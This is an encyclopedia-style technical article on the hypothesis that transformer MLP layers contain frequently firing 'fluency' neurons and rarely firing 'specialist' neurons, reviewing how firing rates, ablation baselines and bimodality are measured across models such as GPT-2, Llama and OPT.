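# Fluency neurons and specialist neurons in transformer layers

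## Neurons, firing and the two-group claim

Fluency neurons and specialist neurons are two hypothetical kinds of hidden unit in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. According to the hypothesis, the neurons in a layer that fire on most tokens keep the text fluent, and those that rarely fire handle specific behaviours, such as refusing a harmful request, admitting ignorance or recalling an obscure name.

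The two-group claim draws on two bodies of research. Engineers measure how often neurons fire because a model runs faster if it can skip the inactive ones. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, look for the neurons responsible for a particular ability.

### How a layer updates a token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears often in this literature, uses 768 numbers per token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. First, the attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can include information from the noun it refers to. Then the feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each token independently, as *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer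 Language Models* (2026) explains.

Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. After the last layer the model turns the total into a probability for every token that could come next.

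The neurons sit inside the feed-forward block. In its plain form, which *Distributed Specialization* (2025) gives with all its terms, the block computes

$$h = \phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}h + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $x$ is the token's residual-stream vector after a rescaling step. The input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands it into a longer list (3,072 numbers in GPT-2 Small), the nonlinearity $\phi$ acts on each number separately, and the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to 768 numbers. The vectors $b$ are learned constants. Each position in the longer list is one neuron, and the number there after $\phi$ is its activation, $h_i$.

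Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one of the numbers. The same block is therefore a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i h_i\, w_i,$$

with $w_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The column never changes once training ends. A neuron can add more or less of its vector, or subtract it, but it has no other vector to add.

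*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 promotes the token "John" in two prompts that have little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

Most current models use a gated block instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, among them SwiGLU:

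$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Every neuron now has two input vectors, one from the gate matrix, which gives $g_i$, and one from the up matrix, which gives $u_i$. Its activation is $h_i = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i)\,u_i$. As before, each neuron adds $h_i$ times its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to the output. Shazeer had no explanation for why gating helped and credited "divine benevolence". *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as still the most widely adopted gated variant and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

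### What counts as firing

Firing is clear-cut in neurons that use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A neuron with a negative input therefore contributes nothing. Meta's OPT models use ReLU, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes, so one can measure how often a neuron in these models fires by counting the tokens on which its output is not zero.

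GELU and Swish are smooth variants of ReLU. GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and Swish multiplies it by the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both leave large positive inputs almost unchanged and map large negative inputs to nearly zero, but moderately negative inputs produce small negative outputs. At $z=-1$, GELU gives about −0.16 and Swish about −0.27. Because the activation is practically never exactly zero, counting firings requires a cutoff. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) counts a GPT-2 Small neuron as firing when its activation is larger than 0.1 in absolute value. Inputs between roughly −1.5 and −0.25 also count as firing, because GELU's output is below −0.1 in that range.

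Gating makes it even harder to define when a neuron is firing. A SwiGLU neuron with a gate input of 3 and a second input of 2 has an activation of about 5.7. If the second input changes to −2, the activation becomes about −5.7, an equally strong contribution in the opposite direction. The "John" neuron works this way, adding its vector with the sign reversed. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, also warn against treating Swish as ReLU, since a weakly negative gate input still gives a nonzero result. With a gate input of −1 and a second input of −10, the activation is about 2.7, whereas with ReLU it would be 0. Some researchers avoid fixed cutoffs and count a neuron as active when it ranks among the strongest in its layer on a given token.

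### Ablation, perplexity and learned features

Researchers use ablation to find out what a neuron is for, since its firing rate doesn't show this. They overwrite the neuron's activation with a constant, run the model again and compare the outputs. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which removes the neuron's contribution. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over a dataset. Arora and colleagues point out that zero ablation is simpler but can push the network into states that don't occur in normal use.

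The choice between mean ablation and zero ablation should matter most for neurons that fire often. If a neuron's activation is near 3 on almost every token, its contribution is close to a constant, which mean ablation keeps and zero ablation removes. A neuron that rarely fires usually has a mean activation near zero, so the two methods have nearly the same effect on it.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's most likely next word is "essential", with probability 0.75. Zeroing the six neurons changes this to "crucial", with probability 0.33.

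On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons changed the next-token probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99 (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, 0 when they are identical). Zeroing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The same was true of zeroing any single neuron in the original group, because the others compensated for it. If ablating a neuron has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the neuron has no role.

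Perplexity is the usual yardstick for damage to a model's general ability to predict text. If the model assigned probability $p_t$ to the token that actually came at position $t$, then over $T$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\Big).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better, and Balogh measured 31.79 for the unmodified GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text. Some papers instead report changes in the loss, which is the quantity in brackets. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would mean a perplexity about 6% higher, so percentages from different papers are not always comparable.

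Perplexity is a flawed measure of fluency because it averages over all tokens, so a model that has forgotten names and dates will score worse even if its grammar is perfect. Conversely, ordinary text contains few refusals, so a model could lose the ability to refuse with hardly any change in perplexity.

Many recent findings concern learned features instead of neurons. A learned feature is a direction in a model's activations that an auxiliary network has identified. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, converts an activation vector into a longer list of feature values and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Its training favours solutions in which most features are zero on any one input. Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons often fire on several unrelated inputs, though Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, has reopened the question of whether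 such features are necessary. The difference matters for the two-group hypothesis because rare firing in a sparse autoencoder is partly a product of its training objective, so a rarely active feature for refusal does not imply a rarely firing neuron for refusal.

### The claim in four parts

The hypothesis bundles together four statements, and each could be true or false on its own, at least once the groups are defined by some cutoff:

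1. The neurons of a layer form two groups by activity, one firing frequently and the other rarely.
2. The frequently firing group carries fluency.
3. The rarely firing group carries specific behaviours.
4. Refusal, abstention (declining to answer because the answer is not known) and the recall of rare entities all belong to that same rarely firing group.

The first part of the claim can be tested by counting how often each neuron fires. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, come closest to stating it outright. They report "two distinct groups" of activation frequencies in Llama-2-7B, with a minority of neurons active on nearly all inputs and a majority active only on some. They use this pattern to rebuild a trained model as a mixture of experts, a design that runs only some blocks of neurons on each token, and they keep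 the most active neurons always on. That design would work reasonably well even if firing rates varied smoothly from low to high, but the two-group claim would then be false, because the boundary between the groups would be arbitrary. The weaker claim that neurons which fire more often tend to contribute more to fluency could still be true.

The engineering papers offer limited evidence for the second part of the claim. Pei and colleagues write that the consistently active neurons capture common knowledge. In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find "universal" neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that are active across many tasks, and hypothesise that they encode knowledge not tied to any task. Common knowledge differs from fluency, and neurons that encode either could be highly active across tasks.

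The "an" neurons fit this part of the claim poorly. Following "an" with a word that starts with a vowel is a clear example of fluency, yet the group's effect is highly selective. Of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed the causal tests of Shilov and colleagues, 99.7% ended in "an". The same experiment included four neurons that the researchers call "always on" because they rank among the five most influential in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. This measures influence on the prediction, which need not match firing rate. When the researchers zeroed every neuron in the six layers except these four, predictions changed greatly, with a median divergence of 3.15. When they also kept the six "an" neurons, the divergence fell to 0.053, although more than 86,000 other neurons were still at zero. At least in those layers, the always-on neurons could not produce this bit of grammar alone,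 though they may do other work that fluent text needs.

The third part of the claim requires that ablating rarely firing neurons disables a behaviour while barely affecting the model's output on most other text, and does so more reliably than ablating frequently firing neurons. Finding a rarely firing neuron with a recognisable trigger is not enough to show this. Rarity also differs from specificity, since a neuron that responds only to closing brackets is specific but would fire often on a corpus of computer code.

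The fourth part makes the strongest claim, that the neurons behind refusal, abstention and rare names all belong to the group that fires rarely, though the three need not share individual neurons. Testing this would require identifying all three sets in one model and measuring their firing rates on the same corpus with the same threshold. Studies of refusal often choose neurons by contrastive selection, which compares their activity on harmful and harmless prompts. But a neuron's activity can differ sharply between those prompts even if it fires on half of all ordinary tokens.

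No known study tests all four parts in one model. The evidence comes from studies of different parts, and results do not transfer easily between models. Even among GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights, just 1–5% of neurons activate on the same inputs, according to the *Primer*. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) describes an orderly arrangement of neurons in GPT-2 Small that does not appear in larger models.

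### Different meanings of "specialist"

Several papers describe neurons as "specialists" or "specialised", but few mean that the neurons fire rarely. Zhao and colleagues average a neuron's activation within each task, then divide the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. They call the neuron specialised if the ratio is high. A neuron that responded only to semicolons would be inactive on nearly all tokens, but it could count as universal by this measure if semicolons were equally common in every task.

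Others define specialisation by subject or language. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a specialised neuron is one whose strongest activations come from particular types of document, such as code or mathematics. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) deals with neurons tied to one language or field of knowledge. The specialists in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) are units in Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, and each responds to exactly one class of token. These classes include common tokens such as newlines and punctuation.

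Balogh's "Specialists" are five neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to paragraph and clause boundaries. Zeroing them lowered perplexity by 0.3%, a slight improvement. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, uses the word for neurons with an outsized influence on the prediction of rare tokens. Such a neuron may fire often, since only the predicted token has to be rare. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) defines a neuron as specialised when its input weights line up with the directions that matter for one cluster of the training data, whatever the cluster's size.

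## How firing rate, strength and bimodality are measured

To measure firing rates, researchers choose a corpus, run the model on it, record each neuron's activation on each token, set a threshold and count. If $h_i(t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on token $t$, its firing rate over $T$ tokens with threshold $\theta$ is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|h_i(t)| > \theta\,\big],$$

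where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

A neuron's measured firing rate depends heavily on the corpus. A neuron that fires on 60% of Japanese tokens and on nothing else has a firing rate of 0.6% on a corpus that is 1% Japanese. Balogh's GPT-2 rates come from 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, whereas *Soft Reasoning* (2025) reports activation rates for a LLaMA model over the first five output tokens of 200 sampled answers to a single question. A neuron could fire often by one of these measurements and rarely by the other.

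The threshold matters as much. One neuron in Balogh's data fires on 70.9% of tokens with a threshold of 0.1 and on 11.3% with a threshold of 1.0. Ranking rules avoid a fixed cutoff, but they predetermine the average firing rate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) recommends keeping roughly the 50 strongest activations in a layer on each token. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, that rule sets the average firing rate at 0.5% in any model, so only the differences between neurons are informative.

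A higher threshold can also change what a neuron seems to respond to. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP block using sparse features. The inputs that activated a neuron most strongly were about as recognisably coherent as those of a transcoder feature, but inputs from the neuron's whole activation range were less coherent. Raising the threshold may therefore make the same neuron appear to fire more rarely and be more specialised, which is the association that the two-group hypothesis predicts.

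The same problem affects comparisons between neurons and learned features. In layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron typically fired about a third as often as the neuron did. Firing rates also depend on the design of the auxiliary network. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used a formula almost identical to the one above to measure firing in many sparse autoencoders. In several designs, the most active feature typically fired on at least 99% of inputs, compared with about 60% in designs that keep only a fixed number of features per input.

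### Strength and contribution

Firing rate gives a barely active neuron the same weight as a very active one. The mean absolute activation takes strength into account:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|h_i(t)|.$$

Consider a neuron A with an activation of 0.2 on 80% of tokens and a neuron B with an activation of 12 on 0.1% of tokens, both at zero otherwise. Which one counts as more active depends on the measure:

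| Measure | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate, threshold 0.1 | 80% | 0.1% |
| Firing rate, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.16 | 0.012 |
| Root mean square activation | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Largest activation | 0.2 | 12 |

The mean absolute activation doesn't account for the length of a neuron's output vector, which varies between neurons. The size of a neuron's contribution on a token is its absolute activation times that length, $|h_i(t)|\,\lVert w_i\rVert_2$. If B's output vector were 20 times as long as A's, B would have the larger average contribution despite its lower mean absolute activation.

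Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, use contribution to decide which neurons count as active. They measured it in Llama-2-7B, whose gated neurons almost never produce an exact zero, and found a long-tailed distribution in which most contributions are small and a few are large. To choose a cutoff $\epsilon$, they introduced a measure of how much of the layer's output the small contributions account for, the cumulative errors of tail truncation, or CETT:

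$$\mathrm{CETT}(x) = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{i\in\mathcal D} n_i(x)\big\rVert_2}{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)\rVert_2}, \qquad \mathcal D = \{\,i : \lVert n_i(x)\rVert_2 < \epsilon\,\}.$$

Here $n_i(x) = h_i w_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ adds, and $\mathcal D$ is the set of neurons below the cutoff on that token. The numerator is the length of the sum of the vectors from neurons in $\mathcal D$, so small contributions that point in opposite directions cancel. The researchers set an upper limit for the average CETT. They then take several quantiles of the contributions as candidate cutoffs and search for the largest one that keeps the average CETT within the limit.

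In Llama-2-7B, dropping the weakest 70% of neurons on each token gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered average benchmark performance by about 1%, while dropping 95% lowered it by more than 5%. Zhang and colleagues also trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with four different activation functions. In all four, performance began to fall faster at a CETT of about 0.2, so they suggest that value as the limit. This cutoff is less arbitrary than a fixed number such as 0.1 because it is based on the layer's own output, but a small change in that output could still matter for a rare prediction.

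These percentages measure sparsity, the share of neurons inactive on a typical token, which can be the same whether or not a layer has two groups of neurons. If 70% of neurons are inactive on a typical token, the average neuron fires on 30% of tokens, but this could be because every neuron fires on 30% of tokens or because 30% of neurons always fire and the rest never do.

### Neurons that fire too rarely to measure

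A neuron with a true firing rate of $f$ has a chance of $(1-f)^T \approx e^{-fT}$ of never firing in a sample of $T$ independent tokens. If it fires once in 10 million tokens on average, it has about a 13.5% chance of never firing in 20 million. In a sample of 512,000 tokens, the size of Balogh's, the chance is 95%. Some apparently dead neurons may therefore just fire very rarely. If a neuron never fires in 20 million tokens, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million.

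Real tokens are not independent, which makes the problem worse. A neuron for an obscure name might fire ten times in one article and then not again for 100 million tokens. Its average rate is still one in 10 million, but the chance that it never fires in a sample of 20 million tokens rises to about 82%, because it fires only if the sample includes one of those articles. Balogh accounts for this dependence when estimating uncertainty by resampling whole sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than single tokens.

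### Why counting positive activations fails for gated neurons

Many studies count a neuron as active whenever its value is above zero. This works for ReLU. With gated neurons, researchers have to choose between the gate value, $\mathrm{Swish}(g_i)$, and the full activation, $\mathrm{Swish}(g_i)\,u_i$. *Soft Reasoning* uses the gate value, as do most studies of language-specific neurons. However, the gate value ignores $u_i$, so it can be large even when $u_i$ is zero and the neuron adds nothing to the output.

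Counting how often the full activation is positive can miss differences in strength between languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across neurons and seven languages, the gate value is positive about 25% of the time and the full activation about 50% of the time. A neuron could have activations near ±5 in Japanese and near ±0.1 in English and still be positive on half the tokens in both languages.

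This undermines a common way of finding language neurons, activation probability entropy. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) explains the method, which starts from the share of tokens in each language on which a neuron is active. Dividing these shares by their total gives proportions $\tilde r_k$, one for each language $k$, and the neuron's score is

$$-\sum_k \tilde r_k \log \tilde r_k.$$

The score is zero if the neuron is active in only one language and reaches its maximum if it is equally active in all languages. *Language Arithmetics* filters out neurons with weak activity in every language, then selects those with the lowest 1–5% of scores. With the full activation, almost every neuron is positive about half the time in every language, so almost every score is near the maximum.

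The 2026 study ablated the chosen neurons and divided the average damage to their own language by the average damage to other languages. Choosing neurons by the full activation instead of the gate value lowered this ratio by 74–90% for two entropy-based methods.

Their alternative compares whole distributions. For each neuron, they build a histogram of its values in each language, with 400 bins covering three standard deviations on either side of the mean. For languages $k$ and $k'$ with densities $p^k$ and $p^{k'}$, the overlap coefficient is

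$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p^k(v),\,p^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv.$$

The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no values in common. Two bell curves of equal width whose means are two standard deviations apart have an overlap of about 0.32. The method then splits the languages into two clusters so that the largest overlap between the clusters is as small as possible, and it selects the neurons with the clearest separation. Other measures of distributional shape, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, selected nearly the same neurons. Measures that also depend on the scale of the values, such as the Wasserstein distance, selected different ones.

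On Wikipedia text, the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to their own language as neurons chosen by activation probability entropy. Switching from the gate value to the full activation reduced the ratio of target-language damage to other-language damage by only 29–37%. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons had a negative average gate value on English text, so a count of positive values would have missed them. A low overlap shows that a neuron distinguishes between languages, which is a kind of specificity, but the neuron could still be active on every token, with different values in different languages.

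Using the absolute value, as in the firing-rate formula above, keeps strong negative activations but merges two kinds of firing. For a large positive gate input, $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is roughly

$$gu = \tfrac14\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big].$$

Strong positive activations therefore depend mainly on $u+g$ and strong negative ones on $u-g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that these two input directions are nearly at right angles, and they treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. A neuron could fire often with a positive sign and very rarely with a negative one, and a single firing rate for both signs would hide how rare the negative activations are.

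### Two peaks across neurons and two peaks within one

"Bimodal" can describe two different histograms. The first shows one value for each neuron in a layer, such as its firing rate, and two peaks would support the claim that the layer has two groups of neurons. The second shows a single neuron's activation on each token, and two peaks would mean that the neuron has two typical levels of activity. The GPT-2 neuron with firing rates of 70.9% and 11.3% is an example of the second kind, with one peak near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5.

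Neither pattern implies the other. Every neuron in a layer could switch cleanly between on and off while firing rates varied smoothly across the layer from 0% to 100%. Conversely, each neuron could have a single typical level, near zero for half of the neurons and near 2 for the other half.

Two peaks within a neuron can also come from the mix of texts in the corpus. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations on texts with labelled topics or sentiments. Within one category, a neuron's values roughly formed a bell curve, and for the most relevant neurons, the curves for different categories had different centres. A corpus that was half sports and half business could therefore give such a neuron two peaks, and a third topic could fill the gap between them. Their "neurons" are single entries of a layer's hidden-state vector, not MLP neurons, so the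 same shapes may not appear in MLP neurons. Part of the evidence for the bell curves is that skewness averages near zero across neurons, but this could also happen if many neurons were skewed in opposite directions. Better evidence is that in nearly all neurons, the cumulative distribution stayed within 10 percentage points of a normal one.

### Tests for bimodality

The standard test for more than one peak is the dip test, from Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. It uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of neurons with a firing rate at or below each value. If the distribution has a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If there are two peaks, it has a flatter stretch between two steep ones. For the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Small, the test would work as follows:

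1. Draw the cumulative curve $F_N$ of the measured firing rates.
2. Find the single-peak curve $G$ that comes closest to it.
3. Measure the largest vertical gap between the two curves. This is the dip, $\min_G \max_x |F_N(x) - G(x)|$.
4. Draw many samples of 3,072 values from a uniform distribution and calculate their dips. If the measured dip is larger than nearly all of them, reject the single-peak hypothesis.

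The test compares the data with a uniform distribution because, in large samples, this is the single-peaked distribution hardest to tell apart from one with several peaks. A significant result indicates more than one peak, but not necessarily exactly two.

The test can become less useful when samples are very large. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, explain that the dips of uniform samples shrink as the sample grows, until tiny irregularities become significant. This is less of a problem when testing a few thousand neurons than when testing one neuron's activations on hundreds of thousands of tokens. To calculate a Z-Dip score, they take a sample's dip, subtract the average dip of uniform samples of the same size, and divide by the standard deviation of those uniform samples' dips. This makes scores easier to compare, but the score of a distribution that really has several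 peaks still grows with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many tokens would double it. For very large samples, they propose running the test on a smaller subsample.

The dip test can also miss groups that overlap. When two bell curves have the same width and the same number of points, their sum has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. In simulations with 31,000 points, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that the dip test reliably detected the second peak only when the means were at least about 2.4 standard deviations apart.

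A mixture-model comparison looks for groups instead of peaks. The researcher fits one bell curve to the data, then a weighted sum of two, and checks whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters. *Identification of novel targets for breast cancer by exploring gene switches* does this for gene activity with the Akaike information criterion,

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\log L,$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters and $L$ the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The lower score wins. One bell curve has two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation. Two curves have five, including the weight, so the second curve wins if it raises $\log L$ by more than 3. With 3,072 neurons, that is an average improvement of only about 0.001 per neuron.

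Almost any departure from a bell shape could make two bell curves fit better than one. *Mixture model modal clustering* (2016) shows a single skewed group that needs three bell curves for a good fit, and pairs of bell curves whose sum has only one peak. Firing rates cannot go below zero and may have a long tail, so a better fit with two curves would be weak evidence of two groups.

van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, measured how often a model comparison of this kind goes wrong. He took one that neuroscientists had used on brain recordings and applied it to simulated language-model responses that varied smoothly. It found two states in 989 of 12,000 datasets, and in 651 of 1,000 in the setting where the simulated items differed most. The one-state model assumed that all items had the same threshold, so two states fitted the differences between items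 better. A study of neurons would run the same risk if its one-group model were a plain bell curve.

A third measure, the bimodality coefficient, combines skewness and kurtosis, which describe how lopsided and how heavy-tailed a distribution is. In large samples, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{BC} = \frac{\text{skewness}^2 + 1}{\text{excess kurtosis} + 3},$$

and values above 5/9 supposedly indicate two peaks. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, show that strong skew alone can push a single-peaked distribution over this limit. An exponential distribution, which has one peak at zero and a long tail, scores exactly 5/9. Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, compared all three approaches in simulations, and Pfister and colleagues report that the results favoured the dip test overall.

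### How axes, thresholds and pooling change the peaks

Researchers often plot firing rates on a logarithmic axis because the rates range from nearly 100% to less than one in a million. A log axis can create a peak, because bars of equal width on it cover very different ranges. A bar from 10% to 100% covers a range 100 times as wide as a bar from 0.1% to 1%, and may contain more neurons for that reason alone. *In search of noise-induced bimodality* (Kim and Sauro, 2012) gives an example from cell biology in which a distribution with one peak, or barely two, has two clear peaks on a log axis. A linear axis can instead hide peaks, since clusters of neurons at 0.01% and 1% would both fall into the first bar of a histogram with bars 5 percentage points wide.

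Neurons with no recorded firings don't appear on a logarithmic plot of firing rates, because zero has no logarithm. If the researcher gives them a small positive value instead, they pile up at the plot's left edge. *A Computational Framework to Emulate the Human Perspective* describes the same artificial pile-up in measurements of cells.

A threshold can produce two peaks in the histogram of firing rates even when the neurons' average activations have only one. Suppose that each neuron's activation varies from token to token along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the neuron fires when its activation exceeds a threshold. The neurons differ only in their average activation, and these averages also form a bell curve, centred on the threshold with a standard deviation of 2. About 21% of the neurons would then fire on fewer than 5% of tokens and another 21% on more than 95%,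 while only 5% would have a firing rate between 45% and 55%, so the histogram would have a peak at each end. If the averages had a standard deviation of 1, every firing rate would be equally common, and with a smaller standard deviation the histogram would have a single peak in the middle. Kim and Sauro describe a similar effect in cells, where a threshold in the response turns a single-peaked signal into a two-peaked one.

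Pooling neurons from different layers can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found that neurons' average contribution grows with depth in Llama-2-7B, while the shape of the distribution stays much the same across layers. With one cutoff for the whole model, neurons in early layers would mostly seem to fire rarely and those in late layers often, even if no single layer had two groups. Pooling can also hide groups if the gap between them falls at a different firing rate in each layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski set a separate threshold for each layer because activation sizes differ so much. Evidence for two groups would be most convincing if a dip test rejected a single peak within one layer, and if the result held for a range of thresholds and on both kinds of axis.

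### Choosing a baseline for ablation

In an ablation experiment, researchers also have to choose the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama argue in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* that ablation can do damage both by removing the information the neuron carried and by putting the model into a state it never normally enters. Only the damage from removing information is evidence of what the neuron does.

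One study looked at neurons in attention blocks rather than MLP blocks. Most had activations centred on zero, so it was reasonable to replace their activations with either zero or the mean. But one neuron in RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, had activations with two peaks, neither of them at zero. If a neuron's activation were −1 on half of all tokens and 3 on the other half, its mean would be 1, and the neuron would never have an activation of 1 or 0.

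Pochinkov and colleagues therefore propose peak ablation, which sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest one. They compared it with zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling, which uses activations from random inputs. The table gives the share of correct top predictions after ablating a random half of the attention neurons:

| Replacement value | OPT-1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
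|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Resampling | 26–30% | 18–27% | 16–25% |

Peak ablation did the least damage here, but the differences between the first three methods were small. In RoBERTa, the order reversed when the researchers ablated 90% of the neurons. If a neuron has two equally common activation levels, peak ablation would also set it to the wrong level half the time.

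A suitable baseline depends on the question. To find out what a neuron does for one language, the 2026 study of language neurons replaced the neuron's gate value with its average over the other languages. The method selects neurons whose values differ greatly between languages, so the replacement changes those values a lot. To check whether the size of the change alone explained the rise in loss, the researchers shifted randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss in the target language by 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

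The ablation baseline can also bias a comparison between frequently and rarely firing neurons. Zero ablation removes the constant part of a frequently firing neuron's contribution, which later layers may depend on. If perplexity rises as a result, the neuron could look important for fluency even if it carried no information about the text.

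## How activity is spread across the neurons of a layer

If a layer had two well-separated groups of neurons, a histogram of its firing rates would have two peaks. Most published measurements only summarise that histogram, by giving the share of neurons that never fire, the share that produces most of the firings, or the number that a model needs on each token. Very different histograms can have the same summary.

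### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded which neurons fired in versions of Meta's OPT with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, which outputs exactly zero when a neuron is inactive, so they didn't have to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as firing. They looked for dead neurons, which never fire on the corpus examined, using more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, legal texts and medical abstracts.

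In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons never fired. The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and nearly every neuron in the second half fired at some point. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often.

The layers with the most dead neurons were also the ones whose live neurons fired most rarely. Even for a layer in which 70% of neurons are dead, that fits a single peak at zero with a tail better than it fits two separate groups, one silent and one busy. Some of the dead neurons may also respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, as the researchers acknowledge, which would make the boundary between dead and live neurons less clear.

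The clearest difference in these results is between early and later layers. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with shallow patterns such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons to dedicate some to single patterns. Later layers represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron has to help represent many of them.

The 350M OPT model was an exception, as it had no dead neurons and its neurons each responded to more than a few tokens. Unlike the other OPT models, it applies the rescaling step after each block instead of before it. A small design choice like this may change how activity is spread across neurons, so it is risky to generalise from one family of models to another.

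Many live neurons in the early layers had very narrow triggers. The researchers called a neuron a token detector if it met three conditions:

1. No more than five different tokens account for at least 95% of its firings.
2. It fires at least 95% of the time when one of its detected tokens appears.
3. The tokens that meet the second condition together account for at least 95% of its firings.

The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. One fires on "weather" and its capitalised variants. The detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below it did not.

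More than 80% of the detectors add a vector that makes the token that triggers them less likely to come next. For example, the "weather" neuron makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next token and "weather" less likely. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes information about the current token while predicting the next one.

Token detectors resemble the specialists of the two-group hypothesis because they respond to a few recognisable inputs. But those inputs can be common words, such as "he", "him" and "himself", which activate another detector in the 66B model. The detectors also do routine word processing, which is very different from a behaviour such as refusing a request.

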